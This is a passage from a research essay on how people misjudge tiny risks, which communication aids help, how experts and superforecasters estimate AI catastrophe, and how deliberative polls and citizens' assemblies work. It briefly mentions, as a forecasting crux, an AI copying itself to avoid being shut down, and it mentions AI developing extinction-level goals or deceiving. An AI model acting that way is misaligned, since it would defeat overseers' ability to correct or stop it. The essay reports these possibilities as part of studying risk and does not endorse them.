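The bottom rows are extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to gambles in which the smallest probability was 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million. They had already warned in their original 1979 paper that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them, so the weights are erratic near zero. A smooth curve can't describe someone who pays nothing at one probability and a large premium at a slightly higher one. It would therefore be a mistake to use the formula to "correct" survey answers about extinction.

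### Telling one tiny risk from another

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could distinguish between very small risks. They gave each person one probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and, in some experiments, asked what the person would pay for insurance. According to Sunstein, the average premium was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. It was also about the same for 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

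The most likely of the first three risks is 100 times as likely as the least likely. Even the prospect-theory formula, with *g* at 0.69, gives it about 24 times the weight, but people seem to have read all three numbers as "small".

The researchers also compared the plant with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents, to see whether people could then judge how safe different plants were. They concluded that people can tell such risks apart only with fairly rich context. People needed comparison scenarios at several points along the probability scale, so that they could draw on their own feelings about how dangerous each one was. For example, someone could place the plant's risk between that of a road they consider risky and one they consider safe.

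Even when people see several risks at once, they respond too little to differences in probability. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, though the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries. These payments were hypothetical, and people may do better with their own money. Car prices do reflect differences in the chance of serious harm. But consumers don't buy protection from an AI catastrophe, so a market can't correct their answers about it.

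### Which aids help

A natural frequency states a risk as a count of people, such as "3 out of 100 people like you". *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that people understand this more easily than a percentage, and that even children can combine evidence correctly when the numbers take this form. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled 35 articles on problems such as estimating the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease. People solved about 4% of the problems when given probabilities and about 24% when given natural frequencies, which is a large gain but still leaves most answers wrong. The problems also mostly involved risks far more common than one in a million.

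Using the same denominator for every risk also helps. Risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50,000 become 50 in 50,000 and 1 in 50,000, which are easy to compare. The drug test above shows that mismatched denominators can badly mislead people with low numeracy, but it compared risks of 5% and 10%, so the evidence that a common denominator helps with tail risks is indirect.

Icon arrays show a whole group as rows of small figures, with those who come to harm coloured in. A systematic review cited in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* found that they improve comprehension, but no more clearly than bar graphs do. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* reports that bar graphs produced higher comprehension scores than icon arrays in a survey of people on Medicaid, the US health programme for those on low incomes. Icon arrays are poorly suited to tail risks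 because, as *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* notes, small probabilities need denominators too large to draw. At 1,000 figures to a page, showing a one-in-a-million risk would take 1,000 pages.

One randomised study tested the arrays on a real risk of about that size. In April 2021, US health officials announced that a few people had developed dangerous blood clots after Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, roughly one for every million doses at the time. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* found that seeing the risk as an array alongside the announcement prevented people from becoming more averse to the vaccine. This shows that a picture can calm people about a tiny risk, but not that they could tell that risk from one ten times larger. A display that made every small risk look negligible would have had the same effect.

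Risk ladders list dangers in order of probability, so that people can see where a new one falls. In Sandman's experiment, which tested tail risks, comparisons with normal levels of risk modestly reduced the effect of outrage, from the equivalent of a 4,000-fold increase in risk to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold increase. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* calls research on ladders inconsistent.

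A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold step the same space, so 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are as far apart as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked separate groups what they would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. People who saw only numbers would pay about the same whatever the size of the reduction, while those who saw a logarithmic scale or an array of 25,000 dots would pay roughly in proportion to it. This is probably the best result for any aid to understanding small risks, though 1 in 25,000 is 40 times as likely as one in a million. Corso and colleagues used the scale to display a risk they had already stated. When people mark their own estimate on such a scale, the choice of its lowest point also suggests an answer, as happened when Karger's team shortened its list of examples.

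Stating a risk over a longer period makes people less likely to round it to zero. In the seat-belt study, 10% of people told the chance of dying per trip said they would wear a belt, compared with 39% of those told the lifetime chance. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments with real money, in which the effect lasted when people decided repeatedly and saw the results of their choices. For AI, a risk per model or per year could be restated as a risk per decade, provided everyone knows which period they are discussing.

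Words are the least precise aid to reasoning about small probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock says in Harvard Kennedy School's *How Should Policymakers Use Forecasting* that "a distinct possibility", a phrase experts use, can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

### What forecasting tournaments can teach

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four large forecasting tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. Some participants took a course in probability that taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the course improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a group that had no training. The course took less than an hour, so a citizens' assembly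 could easily include it.

Using precise numbers also made the forecasters more accurate. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which forecasts mass atrocities, summarises research showing that accuracy fell when researchers rounded people's forecasts into a few broad categories. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, but people at every level of skill, numeracy and training lost some.

These results concern political events that were likely enough for some of them to happen within a year or so. They are weak evidence about how well people forecast tail risks, partly because the tournaments used the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which half the questions are coin flips and half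 concern events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who gives those base rates scores about 0.149. A forecaster who perfectly predicts whether each rare event will happen, but still gives 50% for the coin flips, scores 0.125.

Someone who forecasts 1% for a one-in-a-million event is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but the error worsens their Brier score by only 0.0001 on average. A person could therefore win a forecasting tournament without having learned to distinguish a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

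### Do numerate people judge risks better?

Numeracy protects people from some of the mistakes above. Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, offered people a prize for drawing a coloured jelly bean from one of two bowls, one with 9 coloured beans out of 100 and the other with 1 out of 10. A third of the less numerate people chose the first bowl, where the chance of winning was lower, compared with 5% of the more numerate.

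Numeracy may not bring people closer together on politically contested risks. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 US adults about climate change and found that the most numerate and scientifically literate were the most divided along cultural lines. A later experiment by Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic gave people a table of results to interpret. More numerate people did better when the table was about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about gun control, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. The researchers argued that people use their skill to defend what their group believes.

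Other researchers have challenged both the finding and the explanation. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) repeated the experiment and did not find that numerate people were more biased. People who were made to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering did better, whether or not the right answer suited their politics. Druckman and McGrath (2019) point out that people who sincerely want the truth will still move further apart in their views if they trust different sources. A numerate person with strong prior beliefs also has some reason to check a table more carefully when its result is surprising.

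If Kahan is right, including lessons in probability when training the public on AI risk could widen the partisan gap in concern that YouGov measured in 2026. If the critics are right, they would not, and an exercise in weighing rival interpretations might help. Either way, organisers have a reason to teach probability with neutral examples before anyone mentions AI.

### When the probability itself is in dispute

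Every aid described so far starts from a known probability. A risk ladder can show that one in a million is rarer than death by lightning, but not where a catastrophic AI risk belongs on it. For a risk with no past cases, people also need to understand that the lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) gives a medical example. A contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reactions. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk, with 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of cases. That is 3/167, or 1.8%, so the new agent could still be 12 times as dangerous as the old one. By the same rule, ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 per frontier model would take 3,000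 releases without a catastrophe, even if every release were equally dangerous.

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the probability of a meltdown before they had much operating experience. *Science and Its Limits* discusses an estimate that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, which could have been wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. After 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown, one could say with only about 50% confidence that the true rate was no higher than the pessimistic figure of one in 2,000. The engineers could build their estimate from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the steps that might lead from a frontier model to a catastrophe.

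People also react differently when a probability is ambiguous. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found that fewer people refused to pay anything for insurance when the chance of loss was ambiguous, and that the rest offered more. Raising the ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay, and their level of worry mattered much more. This is some of the closest evidence to the AI case, and it is discouraging, because a panel's answer about what to pay for safety may not depend on which expert it believes, even when the experts' estimates differ a thousandfold.

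People also don't treat competing estimates neutrally. In *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto (2023) found that people consider forecasters less credible when they give low probabilities, in several settings including recession forecasts. Sunstein describes an experiment by W. Kip Viscusi in which people gave more weight to the more alarming of two reports, whether it came from industry or government. Both tendencies would favour an expert who says 10% over one who says 0.1%. Merely discussing a small risk can also raise people's concern about it, even if most of what they hear is reassuring.

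Still, much of the AI dispute is about probabilities large enough for the aids to work. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. In an array of 1,000 figures, these would be about 4 coloured figures and 30. People who can follow a medical leaflet should be able to understand the difference and ask what each group believes that the other doesn't. The aids fail only for someone who thinks the true probability is one in many millions.

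Researchers have recently looked for better ways to estimate these risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that the people who write a catastrophe scenario should not estimate its probability, because a gripping story can make a remote event seem likely. The estimators would work more like insurance underwriters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used structured expert elicitation to assess the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It asked experts to estimate the expected annual harm and their uncertainty, but not to estimate extreme events directly, which it calls "difficult to do intuitively". It suggests breaking that task into smaller steps.

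Breaking a problem into smaller steps can also distort judgement. People who see the low probability of each route to an outcome tend to judge the outcome less likely, even if they also know its total probability. Averaging many experts' forecasts is not a reliable remedy either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that a few expert forecasts miss by so much that the average may never stabilise, however many experts are added.

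The field mostly lacks practice material, meaning rare events whose true probability is known. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied" and that the institute had a project under way. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) has since described a way to create such events. The researchers run a simulated city up to a certain date, then replay its future 1,000 times and count how often something happens, such as a particular disaster. They tested 24 AI models, not people. For events whose true probability averaged 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked the question.

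People could practise estimating probabilities on the same simulated cities and find out immediately how far off they were, which they can't do with forecasts about 2100. But a thousand replays can't measure the probability of events much rarer than 1 in 1,000, so training people on one-in-a-million events would take many millions of replays. Nobody has yet shown that practice on simulated disasters would improve people's judgement of real ones.

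## What do experts and forecasters say, and does argument bring them together?

A public briefing on AI catastrophe has to report someone's estimates, and the most careful ones come from structured elicitation, which follows a fixed procedure. These estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Researchers have twice asked people who disagree to work together, for four months in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023, to see whether argument would bring their estimates together.

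### The panel's forecasts in 2026

The newest figures come from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause, by the end of 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

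A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would claim at least 16 million times as many lives as an accident that killed fifty people. The experts' median probabilities for an AI catastrophe were much lower, and depended on how fast AI improves by 2030. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the medians were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, they were 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years.

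Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, with no scenario specified, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If slow and rapid progress were the only possible scenarios, one person holding all these beliefs would give rapid progress about a one in four chance (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%). This calculation is rough, because the panel also considered a moderate scenario and medians don't necessarily combine this way. Still, a briefing that quoted only the 10% would be using a figure for a future that the experts seem to think less likely than not.

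Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

The institute's summary gives these catastrophe medians only for experts. The public's estimate for the smaller event was lower, at 35%, but its catastrophe estimates might not be. In the 2022 survey, college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI when they answered in percentages, higher than the superforecasters' median.

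The panel's public sample is also unusual. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the researchers invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects through CloudResearch Connect, an online service for recruiting study participants. Too few Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school replied, so the researchers sought out more of both. About 1,400 members of the public took part in the first three waves.

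The researchers weight the answers by a method called raking. They adjust the weights until the sample matches the US population on one characteristic, such as age, then do the same for sex, race, income, education and party. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so they repeat the cycle until the sample matches on every characteristic. Raking can't correct for differences between people who enjoy weeks of forecasting and people of the same age and party who don't. Participants also see background data and spend about half an hour on each survey, so their answers fall somewhere between raw opinion and informed public judgement.

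Selection affects the experts too. Only about 7% of the specialists on the institute's lists took part, and 28% of those participants had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and many people in it worry about human extinction from AI. Giving this group less weight made no meaningful difference to forecasts of AI's progress and effects, but the researchers didn't run that check on forecasts of catastrophe.

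### The Delphi study and its larger numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from 272 experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity should prevent an expert's reputation from giving their opinion extra weight.

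In September 2025 the experts rated whichever of the 24 AI risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of harm at that level within five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and again assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. In October and again in November, the researchers showed the experts charts of everyone's answers, along with the written reasons, and let them revise their ratings. A total of 214 experts completed all three rounds.

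On average, experts gave the highest probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. They put it at 21.5%, or about 12% with precautions. After three rounds, the experts largely agreed about who was most exposed to AI risks and who was most responsible for reducing them, but they still differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was.

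The 21.5% is about 70 times the panel's 0.3% for 2030, but the two figures describe different events. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to, for example, democracy. The panel's threshold for deaths was roughly 800 times higher, and it would class a single $100 billion loss as only a "harm event".

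The harm event is therefore the better comparison. The panel's median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, not far from 21.5%. The match is rough, because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million and the dates differ slightly. Still, the match suggests that most of the 70-fold gap comes from the definition.

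Other differences make the Delphi figures hard to compare with the panel's. The Delphi figures cover five years, while the panel's best-known figures run to 2100. Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the panel reported medians. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some Delphi participants had nominated themselves, and that all of them rated only risks in their own field, where they may be especially worried. They also warn against treating the 24 percentages as a combined chance of disaster, because they never asked for one and the risks overlap.

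Newspapers can add a further error by reporting an average probability as a share of experts. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) said in its headline that "one in five" thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The experts had actually given catastrophic harm from such capabilities an average chance of about one in five.

### Four months of argument in 2022

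The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament directly tested whether argument produces agreement. Its 169 experts and superforecasters first forecast alone, then exchanged reasons and revised their estimates in teams. The organisers paid participants for persuading others as well as for good forecasts.

The long-run forecasts could not be checked until 2100, so forecasters were judged by reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone is trying hard to get the right answer, a person's own best estimate should also be their best guess at what the others will conclude. The method had worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it could reward people for guessing the popular answer, especially when there is little evidence.

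The tournament and the 2026 panel used the same definition of catastrophe, so their medians can go side by side.

| Who gave the estimate | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

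Few people changed their minds during four months of debate, even among those who argued most. At the end, the median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, about an eightfold difference. The experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance at 12% or higher and another quarter at 0.25% or lower, almost a fiftyfold difference.

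Selection may again explain part of the gap between the groups. Among the experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that participants who worried most about AI also gave higher estimates for seemingly unrelated dangers, which suggests that general pessimism affected the answers. Its author thinks the experts were probably too pessimistic, because pessimists may choose to study catastrophes, while superforecasters find out when their forecasts are too optimistic.

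But selection could make other groups too relaxed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or only worried people bother to learn them. We can't tell which from a single survey.

### What happened to the short-run forecasts

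Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 about the near future now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

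Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the AI results do not clearly favour the experts' view of catastrophe. Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts were further off on carbon capture. Expecting rapid change had helped with the AI questions, but here it made forecasts less accurate. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

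Forecasters' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of catastrophe. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. Someone preparing a briefing therefore can't use these scores to decide whom to believe about 2100, although the next batch of answers is due in 2030.

Events may have changed people's views more than argument did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts the same people made, about nine months apart, of how important AI will be by 2040. The forecasts use a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, so it fell further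 behind the experts'. These are forecasts of importance, not danger, and someone can expect AI to be very important without expecting it to cause deaths.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with people recruited because they disagreed about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, took part in eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

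The concerned and sceptical participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, such as one that left fewer than a million people alive. During the debate, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

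Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions that will be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

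One of the report's worked examples helps to show why a good crux achieves so little. A concerned person starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring fact will emerge by 2030. If it does, their estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The two outcomes have to average out to the starting figure, because otherwise the person should already have changed it:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

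There is therefore an 80% chance, by this person's own reckoning, that they will move slightly further from the sceptics.

The two groups agreed about much else. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. They differed mainly over speed. The median concerned participant expected that by 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

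The two groups reached those dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and events by 2030 are unlikely to refute either. But the study had very few participants, and the organisers found the concerned ones through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement. The study shows how committed people respond to argument, and undecided people may respond quite differently.

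### Are the numbers fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such estimates. They say a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and cannot justify it with a number that nobody can explain. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan later helped write the panel's first report.

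An insurer can justify a driver's premium with the accident records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction from AI has no such class. People compare it to animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but those cases provide little evidence about whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent machine. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to damage. No accepted theory links AI progress to extinction in this way.

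That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a forecaster with a good record may exaggerate tail risks, because scores can't reveal it. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this floor, *f*, changes only one forecast in 100, and only slightly. The forecasters' average Brier scores then differ by roughly *f*<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million, while luck makes single scores vary by about 0.3. Detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/*f*<sup>6</sup> forecasts, or a trillion.

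The figure of a trillion forecasts comes partly from the example's setup, in which the two people forecast different events and most of the events are common. Exaggeration shows up after far fewer forecasts if researchers ask only about rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5% (0.99<sup>300</sup>). The problem is still serious, because researchers would need hundreds of rare events that resolve soon, and skill at forecasting them might not carry over to AI.

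Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study or forecast it. They say that if any estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because past research found specialists less accurate. The tournament's resolved questions don't support that preference, since superforecasters and specialists scored about the same on them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is just as doubtful about the estimates and describes producing them as making up a number.

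The usual reply is that a government acts on some probability whether or not it names one. If allowing rapid AI progress brings a benefit *B* and a catastrophe would do harm *H*, then a government that weighs only expected lives should allow it when the added chance of catastrophe is below *B*/*H*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* provides a possible value for *B*. The panel's median expert expected about 1.1 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid than if it is slow. If that saving lasted 25 years, it would come to 27.5 million lives. A catastrophe would kill at least 820 million people, so:

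27.5 million / 820 million ≈ 3.4%.

A government that chose rapid progress for the sake of those lives alone would be acting as if the choice added less than 3.4 percentage points to the risk, while one that refused would be acting as if it added more. This calculation leaves out every other benefit and every loss beyond the deaths, so it can't show which decision is right, but a minister who refuses to estimate the risk still has to make the choice.

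The reply proves less than it may seem to, because a choice shows only which side of a threshold the government is on, and officials may also refuse for reasons unrelated to expected lives, such as lack of consent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a policy should also have to work if the risk is high. That objection seems right to me in substance, but it doesn't make any particular percentage reliable.

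Even badly calibrated forecasts can be useful if researchers collect them repeatedly. Karger told 80,000 Hours that economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, and he wants a similar record for existential risk. A government could learn from a steady rise in the same people's estimates, even if every estimate were too high.

### What a fair briefing can say

A briefing should use one definition of catastrophe and one date. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median forecasts in the tournament and the panel range from about 2% to 12%, and many individual forecasts fall well outside that range. Including the Delphi figures, or the 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration, would make people think the experts were disagreeing about one event when they were answering questions about several different events.

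The briefing can then explain what the estimates depend on. The collaboration's participants disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. People can ask a witness about any of these without knowing how to train a model. The panel's forecasts of benefits should appear beside the risks because both use the same scenarios. The panel's median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

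People also need to know who holds each view and how researchers found those people. The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the AI experts in 2022, but neither group is unanimous, and some prominent specialists are more alarmed than any of the medians suggest. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. A briefing could quote him, but it shouldn't turn "meaningful" into a percentage. It should also separate experts' forecasts from their preferences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop frontier development. That preference is partly a judgement about what risk is acceptable,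 and researchers have no special authority on that question.

AI models are a newer source of forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard of these forecasts in September 2026. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on less ordinary ones, such as what would follow if some other event happened first. Forecasts of catastrophe under slow or rapid progress are conditional in this way, so a briefing should not present the models as a neutral way to settle the disagreement between the human camps.

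Some of the sceptics also see reason to worry. One wrote during the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

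## How do deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies work, and what do they change?

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies recruit people in much the same way, brief them, and let them discuss the briefing. They differ most at the end, when poll participants answer a confidential questionnaire and assembly members write recommendations together.

### A deliberative poll, step by step

The political scientist James Fishkin pioneered deliberative polling. One of the best-documented deliberative polls, America in One Room, took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked.

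NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from a standing panel that represents the US population, and another 844 as a control group. Before anyone saw any material, both groups used a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) to rate 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

The participants then received a booklet with the best arguments for and against each proposal. Specialists with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked it. In Dallas the organisers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Moderators made sure that the main arguments on each side came up. They were trained to hide their own opinions, and they never asked for a show of hands.

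Group discussions alternated with plenary sessions, each lasting 90 minutes. In the plenaries, a balanced panel of experts answered questions that the groups had agreed on. Just before going home, the participants confidentially answered the original questionnaire again. The controls also answered it a second time, without any briefing or discussion.

The format also works online. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford University platform on which software manages the queue of speakers and gives each person up to 45 seconds at a time.

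### A citizens' assembly, step by step

A citizens' assembly often begins when a public authority wants advice on a question and usually hires professionals to run the event. The organisers typically invite randomly chosen households, then draw a balanced group by lot from those who accept. British Columbia's assembly had about 160 members, who met over successive weekends.

Members of a citizens' assembly study briefings, question witnesses and talk in groups with a facilitator. They then draft recommendations, argue over the wording, and settle the final text by agreement or by vote. The commissioning authority receives their report and may promise a formal reply.

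A joint text can contain ideas that were not in any questionnaire. Members might decide, for example, that a company may train a stronger model only if outside testers have the power to stop it. But a joint text can also hide what individuals think. Suppose half the members would accept a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe and the other half would accept none. They might compromise on 1 in 10,000, a figure none of them believes in. Fishkin and colleagues avoid asking for a consensus so that they can study each person's opinion without the group pressuring anyone to conform.

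### What the control group is for

Consider an invented poll with 200 participants and 200 controls. Support for a strict limit on frontier models rises from 40% to 58% among the participants and from 41% to 44% among the controls. Something other than the event, such as a news story, seems to have moved the controls by 3 points, and it probably moved the participants by about as much. The estimated effect of the event is therefore:

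(58 − 40) − (44 − 41) = 15 percentage points.

In a random sample of 200, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 15-point estimate combines four such percentages, so it is less certain than any one of them. If people's first and second answers are moderately related (a correlation of 0.5), the estimate's margin of error is about 10 points, and the true effect could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points.

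The net change is also a poor measure of how many people changed their minds. In a group of 200, a rise from 40% to 58% means 36 more supporters. That could have happened because 36 people switched to support and nobody left, or because 60 switched to support and 24 switched away.

If the poll also asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, the organisers could rank the 200 answers from lowest to highest. With 95% confidence, the population's median answer would lie between the 86th and the 115th. If those two answers were 1% and 3%, the middle person in the country would probably say something between 1% and 3% after the same weekend. The actual risk could still lie outside that range. Recruiting 2,000 people would narrow the range but wouldn't make the median answer a more accurate estimate of the risk.

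The range also doesn't account for the effect of question format. One group's median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the format changed. A median also doesn't show how worried the most worried people are. Ninety of the 200 could raise their answers from 5% to 50% without changing it.

### How far opinions move

Across 21 deliberative polls on subjects from crime to foreign policy, the average opinion moved by about 9% of the length of the scale, or 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The average individual moved by about 20%, or 2 points. The average opinion moved less because many individuals moved in opposite directions, so their changes cancelled out.

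Some changes in Dallas were much larger. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for DACA, which protects people brought to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The table gives average ratings for five of the proposals that had split the parties most.

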